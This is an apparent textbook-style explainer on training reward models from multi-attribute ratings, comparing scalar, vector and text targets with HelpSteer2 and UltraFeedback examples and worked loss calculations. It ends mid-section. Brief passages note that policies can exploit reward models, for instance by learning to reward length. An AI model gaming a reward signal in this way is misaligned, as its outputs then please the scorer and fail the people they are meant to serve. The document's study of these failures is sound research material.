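# Training reward models on multi-attribute feedback with scalar, vector and text-encoded targets

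## Reward models and feedback on several attributes

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use it to improve a second language model, the policy, by training the policy towards higher-scoring responses or by picking the highest-scoring of several responses it generates. They need a learned score because nobody can write a formula for helpfulness as they can for the correctness of a sum. So they collect judgements from people, or from another AI system, and train the reward model to predict the judgement a new response would get. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

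An annotator can say which of two responses is better, or can rate each response separately on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. When each response has several ratings, the trainer has to choose a target, which is what the reward model learns to predict. A scalar target is one overall score. A vector target is a list of numbers, one per attribute, which the model predicts together. A text-encoded target is the same list written as a string, which the model learns to generate token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

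### From text to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimise the instruction-following model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts that model's weights using the reward model's scores for its responses.

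The reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Its backbone is the large network that processes the text. At every token the backbone computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that depends on everything up to that point, so the hidden state at the last token depends on the whole prompt and the whole response. The reward model uses that one vector, h, as its summary of both. The head is a small layer on top that turns h into scores, normally with a single matrix multiplication:

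scores = W h + b

The head returns one number for each row of the matrix W, so going from one number to five doesn't require changing the backbone. A reward model with a text-encoded target doesn't need this extra head because it keeps the language model's output layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Training uses a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the label. The training algorithm computes the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, then repeats this with the next batch. For a preference pair (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one), the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model and falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. For ratings, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and given ratings.

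Developers can use a trained reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats with the updated policy. Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers can also combine the two by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

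In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reward model can improve a policy's responses. They sampled up to sixteen responses per prompt from a 13-billion-parameter policy and compared the one the reward model scored highest with the answer of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A single response, with no selection, won 76.5% of the comparisons, the best of two won 84.6%, and the best of sixteen won 91.5%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model, in 80 rounds of 512 responses each, raised the policy's average win rate on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and had also written most of the fine-grained labels used to train the reward model, so the results are somewhat circular. As a partial check, human judges picked the trained policy as the winner in 64.3% of 266 comparisons, while GPT-4 picked it in 67.3%.

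Selecting responses by score also promotes any that the reward model overrates, which is how reward hacking starts. The labels used to train the reward model are therefore important.

### Five ratings per response

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that Nvidia released in June 2024, is a standard source of labels on several attributes. More than 95% of its prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Each prompt has two responses from different sources. Most of the responses come from Nvidia's own models of various sizes, and human writers wrote a small share. Annotators in the United States, about 1,000 in all, rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

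At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 annotators per response. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because early trials suggested that this gave better calibrated scores, which should reflect when one response is much better than the other. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 rated responses.

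| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Mean | Agreement (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | of no use at all | fully in the spirit of the request | 2.87 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | entirely wrong, or off the task | accurate, with nothing missing | 2.96 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | incomprehensible | clear and consistent throughout | 3.64 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
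| Complexity | language a child can follow | language of an expert | 1.70 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | as short as it could be | long or wordy for the request | 2.00 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

On three of the five scales, helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a 4 is better than a 0. The other two, complexity and verbosity, describe style, and whether a high or low score is better depends on the prompt. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song, with a yes-or-no question about whether it contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A second response, which gives the same answer in a full sentence, also gets 4 for correctness and coherence, but it gets 1 for complexity, 2 for verbosity and only 3 for helpfulness.

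A bad answer can also get very different scores on different attributes. In another example from the guidelines, a response that blames eczema on a tainted soul scores 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is easy to follow.

### How far the raters agree

To check the ratings, Wang and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa, a statistic that sets the disagreement between raters against the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

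κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than they would if each drew ratings at random from their own distribution of scores. The table reports quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ordered ratings because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A 0 against a 4 therefore counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. The kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness means that squared disagreement was about 21% of the level expected by chance. For coherence, with a kappa of 0.428, it was about 57%.

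The low agreement figure for coherence partly reflects how little the scores vary. Nearly every response in HelpSteer2 is coherent, so the scores bunch near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness. This makes the disagreement expected by chance small, and a few one-point differences between raters bring the observed disagreement close to it. If chance disagreement is taken as twice the variance of the published labels, the average squared gap between two raters is roughly 0.5 for coherence and 0.7 for helpfulness, so the annotators were probably no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness. The coherence labels are still hard for a reward model to learn from, because they vary little and much of that variation comes from differences between raters.

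Heavy cleaning also raised the final agreement figures. In the first round of annotation, kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. Nvidia and its contractor Scale AI then clarified the guidelines for edge cases, removed annotators whom they judged unreliable, and kept only the three ratings per response that agreed best. Kappa for helpfulness rose to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. The final dataset leaves out about half of the annotations. Because some of the gain came from selecting ratings that agreed rather than from better annotation, two new annotators rating a new response would probably agree less than 0.791 suggests.

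Annotators also disagree when they compare responses instead of rating them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published annotators' preferences between the same pairs of responses. Kappa was 0.489 before filtering, close to the unfiltered value for helpfulness ratings, and similar filtering raised it to 0.878.

### How far the attributes overlap

Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so a linear prediction of one from the other accounts for about 89% of the variation. A trainer who already has the helpfulness score therefore learns little more from the correctness score on most responses. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.060 with helpfulness, which accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation.

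Correctness and helpfulness ratings may be near-duplicates partly because the guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness, so a response that leaves out something the user asked for loses points on both. The quality of the responses also matters. In the original HelpSteer, whose responses came from a single weaker model, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.853, and coherence predicted helpfulness better than it does in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's explanation is that once almost every response is coherent, factual accuracy determines which ones are useful.

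A third possibility is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response influences the score for every attribute. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in essay marking, where people and AI judges had scored the same traits. It estimated residual halo, the overlap between trait scores that remains after a statistical calibration. The two human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays and 0.53 and 0.59 on another. The AI judges had medians of 0.19 and 0.37, and none exceeded the higher human value on either set. However, the estimates varied a great deal with the calibration. The study also warns that a high raw correlation between traits is not by itself evidence of halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once. For the same reason, the 0.943 does not by itself show a halo effect.

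The verbosity labels do measure something, since raters agree on verbosity more than on coherence (0.548 against 0.428), but their correlation with helpfulness is near zero, so they are little use for predicting it. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of HelpSteer2 over its predecessor, where the correlation was 0.256, because a reward model trained on the newer data is less likely to learn to favor long answers.

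The five ratings per response therefore provide much less than five independent pieces of information about quality. Helpfulness and correctness ratings measure nearly the same thing. Verbosity ratings measure style fairly reliably. Coherence and complexity ratings have a kappa near 0.43, so more than half of the variation in a single annotator's ratings is probably disagreement between raters. Averaging over three annotators reduces that share but does not eliminate it.

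### Labels from an AI judge

HelpSteer2 used a thousand annotators and discarded half of their work. The alternative is to have a strong language model write the ratings, as in UltraFeedback, the best-known dataset of this kind. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of seventeen, answer each one. This produced 255,864 responses, about twelve times as many as in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each.

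Three measures were meant to make GPT-4's scores more consistent. GPT-4 received a written standard for each score on each attribute, received all four responses to an instruction in one prompt so that it could rate them against each other, and had to give a reason for every score. To test the result, three students judged 400 comparisons, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. The students agreed with one another at a similar rate, between 54.7% and 58.1%. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

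Attribute scores can help even when a reward model has a single output. Cui and colleagues trained one version on the average of the four attribute scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same human preference data to both. Mean accuracy on four sets of human preferences was 71.0% with the averaged scores and 69.9% with the overall score. Most of the gap came from one set, WebGPT, where accuracy was 65.2% against 62.0%. Cui and colleagues point out that GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the attribute scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, so the gain could come from seeing the responses together as much as from the finer labels.

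Different people err in different directions, so averaging their labels cancels some of the errors, while a single AI judge repeats the same bias in a quarter of a million labels. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can favour certain answer positions, lengths and styles. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, add that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of the labels. They also argue that the judge's accuracy limits the quality of the data. GPT-4 chose the better response in 86.0% of cases on a standard test, well behind the best reward models trained on careful human annotation.

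That cap comes from a 2023 judge, and a stronger one would raise it. Newer judges still fail, sometimes in ways specific to rating several attributes. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) ran thirteen open-weight models as judges. They describe cases in which a judge gives every response close to full marks, or scores one attribute well and another badly, producing scores that look plausible individually but not together. Some judges return malformed output, which the scoring software records as zero on every attribute. This happened in 0.6% of cases on average for HelpSteer2 prompts, and in 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. A training pipeline has to catch these errors before the reward model learns from them.

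### Datasets and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The older datasets are still widely used. Acharya and colleagues test their judges against HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) draws its 148,211 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, the original HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and two benchmarks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, train on a corpus pooled from several public datasets for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. It has 569,000 samples and 19 attributes, but each sample is labelled for only some of them, so the loss has to skip the missing labels.

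Other groups generate new labels but reuse older designs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses UltraFeedback's prompt templates to generate and annotate responses. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses two teacher models to score responses on five standard dimensions, which avoids the mix of scales in the ArmoRM corpus. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a human-labelled set of 10,461 comparisons that records separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with preference strength.

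Nvidia's HelpSteer series has moved away from attribute ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each comparison includes one overall preference and a short justification. Annotator agreement after filtering, measured by kappa, is 0.890. Anyone who wants human scores on several attributes of the same response still depends largely on HelpSteer2, and the alternative is to use an AI judge.

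Comparisons of reward models often use two benchmarks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model scores a verified better response above a worse one, across ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can pick the right response when the wrong one contains only a subtle error and may be longer or more neatly formatted.

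Random guessing scores 50% on either benchmark. RewardBench scores initially differed widely between training datasets. A Llama 3 70B reward model reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 but only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response and weaker responses. By 2025 the top models had passed 95%. HelpSteer3-Preference also reported artefacts in RewardBench, such as correct mathematical answers appearing in one format and wrong ones in another, and adopted RM-Bench as a harder replacement.

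### One record as three targets

An invented record in the HelpSteer2 format illustrates the differences between targets. Two responses, A and B, answer the same prompt. Annotators rate each on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, in that order. A receives the ratings 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 and B receives 3, 4, 4, 1, 1. Under the guidelines, these ratings mean that both responses are mostly helpful with some room for improvement. A is mostly accurate with a little missing, and on the long side, while B is fully correct, short and in plain language. When asked to choose, the annotators slightly prefer B.

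Annotators often prefer one of two equally helpful responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they had six options for stating a preference, from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other, and a seventh for pairs in which neither response is valid, but none for a tie. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness, but they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness. About 27% of all pairs tie on helpfulness, so roughly one pair in eight is like A and B, with equal helpfulness but a consistent preference.

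The three targets write the record down as follows:

- Scalar: B preferred to A, strength 1 out of 3
- Vector: A = (3, 3, 4, 2, 3); B = (3, 4, 4, 1, 1)
- Text: A = `helpfulness:3,correctness:3,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:3`; B = `helpfulness:3,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1`

The scalar line records which response the annotators preferred and how strongly, but not why. They may have preferred B for its correctness, its brevity or something that none of the five attributes covers. The vector and text lines contain the same ten numbers, which show the one-point lead in correctness, but neither includes the annotators' preference. Comparing the responses on helpfulness alone would produce a tie. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 ratings into preference pairs for another training method, they took the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner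 and discarded all ties, so they would have discarded a pair like this one.

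## Training on a single preference score

With a scalar target, the training data contain only choices between responses, such as the annotators' slight preference for B over A. The loss has to connect each choice to scores for the two responses, which nobody has observed. Most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

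### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge choosing B over A is B's share of their combined strength:

P(B preferred to A) = p_B / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network can output negative numbers, so Lambert writes the strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_B) gives a formula that depends only on the gap between the two scores:

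P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)) = σ(r_B − r_A)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reward model scores B 0.8 higher than A, the probability is 0.69, a prediction that 69 judges in 100 would choose B.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over pairs, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum to minimise. Each pair in which annotators preferred B contributes

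L = −log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss for a gap of 0.8 is −log 0.69 = 0.371. If the annotators had preferred A, the same two scores would have given a loss of 1.171.

Bradley and Terry's method suits players who meet many times. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) give the example of a chatbot leaderboard with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward-model data, annotators usually compare each response only once. A dataset of N responses then has N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of N log N. A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network trained on such comparisons with the Bradley-Terry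 loss, using fixed text features, can recover the true differences in reward. They also argue that picking the best response requires only ranking the responses correctly, which a model can also learn with other losses.

### How strongly each pair pulls

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap r_B − r_A is σ(r_B − r_A) − 1. Its size equals the probability that the model assigns to the choice the annotators rejected, and it determines how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart. The size is 0.953 when the rejected choice scores three points higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.310 when the preferred choice leads by 0.8 and 0.047 when it leads by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining. By the formula, the largest gradients come from misranked pairs, where the size approaches 1, although the paper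 attributes them to pairs with similar scores.

The gradient of the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the score gap between responses that the model already ranks correctly. This may be one reason developers usually make only one pass over the data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that further passes caused overfitting.

The size of the weight update also depends on the backbone's summaries of the two responses. The head computes a score as w·h + b, so the gap is w·(h_B − h_A), and the gradient for w is the pull multiplied by h_B − h_A. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two answers are nearly identical, such as two programs that differ by one fatal bug, their summaries are close together and the update is small, even if the model prefers the broken program. Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's loss by the inverse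 of the distance between its summaries. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, while chat and safety scores changed much less.

### What the loss leaves open

The constant b has already dropped out of the gap, and so does anything else that adds the same amount to both scores. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x, and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt:

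(r_B + c(x)) − (r_A + c(x)) = r_B − r_A

Adding the same constant to both responses' scores leaves every preference probability unchanged, and so the loss stays the same too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result for the probabilities as a formal proposition. For example, scores of 1.3 for B and 0.5 for A fit the data exactly as well as −14.2 and −15.0.

Bradley-Terry scores therefore can't be compared across prompts, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores −5 on another. This does no harm in best-of-n selection, where all candidates share the same c(x), or in reinforcement learning algorithms that subtract the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which removes c(x). It is a problem when discarding all responses below a fixed score. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would put all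 scores on the same scale, up to one overall constant. Comparisons are usually kept within one prompt, but Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in doing so.

### Using the strength of the preference

The loss so far uses only the direction of the choice. According to Lambert, most trainers discard the rest, even when annotators have recorded how much better one response is. Two variants put the strength m back in, where 1 means slightly better, 2 better and 3 much better. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 introduced the margin loss, which subtracts m from the gap. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the whole loss by m:

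L_margin = −log σ(r_B − r_A − m)

L_scaled = −m log σ(r_B − r_A)

The annotators preferred B only slightly, so m is 1. The table also gives values for stronger preferences, with the gap held at 0.8. In every row, the regular loss is 0.371 and its pull is 0.310.

| Strength m | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin pull | Scaled pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.371 | 0.550 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 1.463 | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.620 |
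| 3 | 2.305 | 1.113 | 0.900 | 0.930 |

The regular loss trains the model to score B above A, and widening the gap further reduces the loss less and less. Under the margin loss, B has to lead by about m points before the gradient starts to shrink. A lead of one point on a "much better" pair gives a loss of 2.127, the same as ranking a "slightly better" pair the wrong way round by one point. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from predictions it already gets right. But the gradient on that pair still widens the gap in the correct direction, so any damage would have to come through its effect on other pairs.

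The scaled loss sets no minimum gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. With m = 3, it counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. When the preferred response leads by 0.8 points, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of almost equal size. The scaled loss corrects large errors more strongly. If the model scores the preferred response three points below the rejected one, the gradient's size is 2.86 under the scaled loss and just under 1 under the margin loss.

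Counting strong preferences several times can also change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose that annotators compare a short answer with a long one in 100 very similar pairs, slightly preferring the short answer in 60 and finding the long answer much better in the other 40. The regular loss is lowest when the short answer scores 0.41 higher. The scaled loss counts each strong preference three times, which gives the long answer 120 votes to the short answer's 60, so it is lowest when the long answer scores 0.69 higher. Wang and colleagues expect this weighting to make training more robust, because annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones.

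Nothing in either variant determines that "much better" should count for exactly 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1 in one of its baselines, which it calls a margin loss although it multiplies the loss as the scaled version does. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these losses come with no account of how people choose between "slightly better" and "better". Their alternative, ordinal regression, learns a set of thresholds on the gap together with the reward model. If t1 and t2 are the thresholds at which "slightly better" begins and ends, then

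P(B slightly better) = σ(t2 − gap) − σ(t1 − gap)

With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap of 0.8 gives "slightly better" a probability of 0.24 and "much better" 0.10. The thresholds also allow for ties, which the Bradley-Terry model does not. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, this model predicted the strength of the preference to within one level 72.5% of the time. A reward model trained with the margin loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did so 48.7% of the time.

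The evidence on which variant ranks responses best is mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models on two datasets and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven of the twelve comparisons, and the best version of ordinal regression had the highest average of all six methods in seven of the twelve. The scaled loss also won in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Xie and colleagues compared both losses with the regular loss on two models. The margin loss lowered average accuracy by about a point on both, while the scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points on one and lowered it by 0.4 on the other. Meta dropped the margin term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Strength labels seem to contain useful information, but none of these losses uses it reliably enough to have become standard.

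### Two routes to one preference

When feedback covers several attributes, the trainer must either have the annotators reduce it to one choice or compute that choice from their ratings.

HelpSteer2-Preference took the first route. Scale AI sent each pair to three to five annotators, who first rated both responses on the five attributes, then picked one of the seven options and justified the choice in writing. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. The guidelines ranked instruction-following as the most important reason for a choice, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to use "much better" for cases such as a right answer against a wrong one, and "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste. If everything else was equal, they had to prefer the shorter response.

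Annotators applied the scale more loosely than the guidelines specified. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for pairs with no difference in instruction-following or correctness, yet 58% of the pairs marked this way differed by one point in helpfulness. Annotators also preferred the second response somewhat more often than the first, in 41.6% of pairs against 36.5%. They tended to rate the second response as more helpful too, so stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses.

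Wang and colleagues filtered the choices in the same way as the ratings, then averaged the three that remained for each pair and rounded to a whole number. Rounding reintroduced ties. For example, two slight preferences for one response and one for the other average a third of a point, which rounds to zero. They also removed the 22% of pairs that ended at zero, leaving 7,118. These include the 45.5% of tied-helpfulness pairs in which, as with A and B, annotators consistently preferred one response.

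The second route needs a rule for turning ratings into a winner. One earlier conversion of UltraFeedback took the response with the highest average over the four attributes as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. The rule matters a great deal for A, rated (3, 3, 4, 2, 3), and B, rated (3, 4, 4, 1, 1):

- Helpfulness alone: 3 against 3, a tie
- Mean of helpfulness, correctness and coherence: 3.33 against 3.67, so B wins
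- Mean of all five attributes: 3.0 against 2.6, so A wins

The last rule produces preferences that contradict the annotators' because it treats complexity and verbosity as merits. A computed preference at least has a known basis, and the trainer can change the rule and relabel the whole dataset in seconds. Directly collected preferences include considerations that no attribute covers, and they produced a slightly more accurate reward model when Wang and colleagues compared the two methods. However, collecting them requires a second round of human judgement, and the labels do not record the reasons for each choice.

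### What one label hides

The preference label for responses A and B doesn't show whether the annotator chose for correctness, brevity or simplicity. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the scalar reward as standing for whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using.

Suppose a toy reward model's score is a weighted sum of the five attributes, and the current gap is 0.8. The gradient for each weight is the pull, 0.310, multiplied by the difference between B and A on that attribute. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on correctness rises by 0.031, while the weights on complexity and verbosity fall by 0.031 and 0.062. Brevity gets twice as much credit as correctness because the responses differ by two points on verbosity and one on correctness. This would happen even if every annotator had chosen B only for its correctness.

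Other pairs can correct the mistake if annotators prefer the longer response about as often as the shorter one, because the changes to the verbosity weight then largely cancel. The mistake persists when an attribute regularly accompanies the preferred response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives length as the usual case, because a longer response is more likely to contain whatever the annotator wanted. The model then learns to reward length itself, which a policy can exploit.

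The written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference give some idea of how much information a single preference score leaves out. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the attributes each justification discussed. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. The average justification therefore discusses about two of the five attributes, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses none of this information. A correct choice is also weak evidence of a good reason, since there are only two options. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when reward models wrote a critique before choosing, 20–30% of their correct choices came with a flawed critique.

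### Whether separate attributes survive inside the model

The single score hides the reasons for a preference, but the backbone's summary h might still contain them. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) tested this with linear probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from h, such as whether a response is correct or verbose, while the reward model's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, information about that attribute can be extracted from h with a single matrix multiplication. The study covered harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, each with an easy version (two classes) and a hard version (three).

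On the easy version, probes on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on a large preference dataset, averaged 79.6%, against 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. On the hard version, the averages were 67.0% and 62.0%. The gain was largest for harmlessness, at 10.5 points on the easy version, compared with only 3.2 points for correctness. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as reward models also trained on preference data, so the gap probably reflects more or better preference training rather than the effect of preference training itself. No model they tested ranked near the top on every attribute.

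Some of the high accuracies mean little. The probes for five reward models all score exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, which suggests that they predict the more common class every time. The helpfulness result is more informative because the GPM probe reached 71.1%, while the larger class makes up about 58% of the examples.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on varying amounts of preference data and used each to train a policy. Probe accuracy on an attribute correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting policy beat its starting point on that attribute. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they had seen, and more data could have improved both probe accuracy and win rate without one causing the other. In a more direct test, they measured how far each response's h was from the typical values of h for each attribute class. Skipping policy updates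 on responses far from every class raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

Preference training therefore leaves at least some attributes readable in h, but a successful probe does not show that the reward depends on them. The head computes the reward along one direction, w, and a probe for correctness may use a different direction. In an illustration from Huo and colleagues, a reward model scores a short, accurate answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one at −0.92. We cannot tell from these scores alone whether the model is rewarding accuracy or brevity.

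## Training on a vector of attribute scores

A vector target uses the annotators' ratings directly. Response A is a separate training example labelled (3, 3, 4, 2, 3), and the loss never compares it with B. The standard method, multi-attribute regression, gives the reward model one output per attribute and trains each output to predict that attribute's rating. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this method as less explored than Bradley-Terry training, although regression models have ranked first on RewardBench several times.

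### One output per attribute

The best-known example is Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Nvidia built on a language model with 340 billion parameters. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the developers replaced the layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token with a linear head. The old layer used about 4.7 billion weights to turn a hidden state of 18,432 numbers into scores for 256,000 tokens. The new head uses only 92,160 weights to turn the hidden state at the token that ends the response into five scores, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute.

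Nvidia had already moved to this design in *HelpSteer*, where Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced an earlier attribute-predicting language model with a regression head because they found that the regression head worked better.

The loss is the sum of the squared errors. If s_k is the rating on attribute k and ŝ_k is the prediction, then

L = Σ_k (ŝ_k − s_k)²

Suppose that the model predicts (2.6, 2.9, 3.7, 1.8, 2.2) for response A.

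| Attribute | Rating | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.7 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Verbosity | 3 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The loss is 0.94, and verbosity accounts for about two thirds of it. The gradient for each output is twice its error, so this example pushes the verbosity prediction up twice as hard as the helpfulness prediction. Once a prediction equals its rating, its gradient is zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap between two responses' scores indefinitely.

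The ratings also fix the scale, so adding one point to all five predictions would raise the loss from 0.94 to 2.34. As HelpSteer2 points out, a trainer can therefore compare these scores across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

The sum is unweighted, so attributes whose ratings vary more contribute more to the loss. On HelpSteer2, a model that always predicted each attribute's mean rating would have an expected loss of 4.71, the sum of the five variances. Helpfulness and correctness contribute 3.22 of that, more than two thirds, because their standard deviations are almost twice those of the other attributes.

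### The pull towards the average rating

Suppose that half of the annotators give a response 4 for helpfulness and the other half give it 0. The expected loss for a prediction p is

½(p − 4)² + ½(p − 0)² = (p − 2)² + 4

The best prediction is 2, a rating that nobody gave. For any set of ratings, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean rating, plus the variance of the ratings. The model can reduce only the first term, so it learns to predict the mean.

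Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, objects that predicting the mean rating hides disagreement. A response that some users find excellent and others find poor can get the same score as one everyone finds mediocre, so the policy may learn to generate divisive responses. Nvidia's filtering left few extreme disagreements in HelpSteer2, but milder ones remain. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 4 pull the prediction towards their mean, 2.67.

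A single predicted score doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues needed a probability for each possible rating for another training method, so they spread the prediction into a bell-like curve whose width depends only on the prediction. A prediction of 2 gives a curve with one peak around 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, whether the annotators all chose 2 or split between 0 and 4. Dorka instead predicts several quantiles of the ratings.

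Predictions also move towards the middle when annotators agree but the model cannot tell two responses apart. If a sound proof with a rating of 4 and a flawed one with a rating of 1 produce nearly the same hidden state, the best prediction for both is 2.5. The predictions therefore vary less than the ratings. If a well-fitted model explained half of the variance in helpfulness, its predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 1.27 for the ratings.

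### How attributes help or disturb each other

All five outputs depend on the same hidden state h, so an error on one attribute changes the features that the others use. If w_k is the row of the head for attribute k, the gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Σ_k 2(ŝ_k − s_k) w_k

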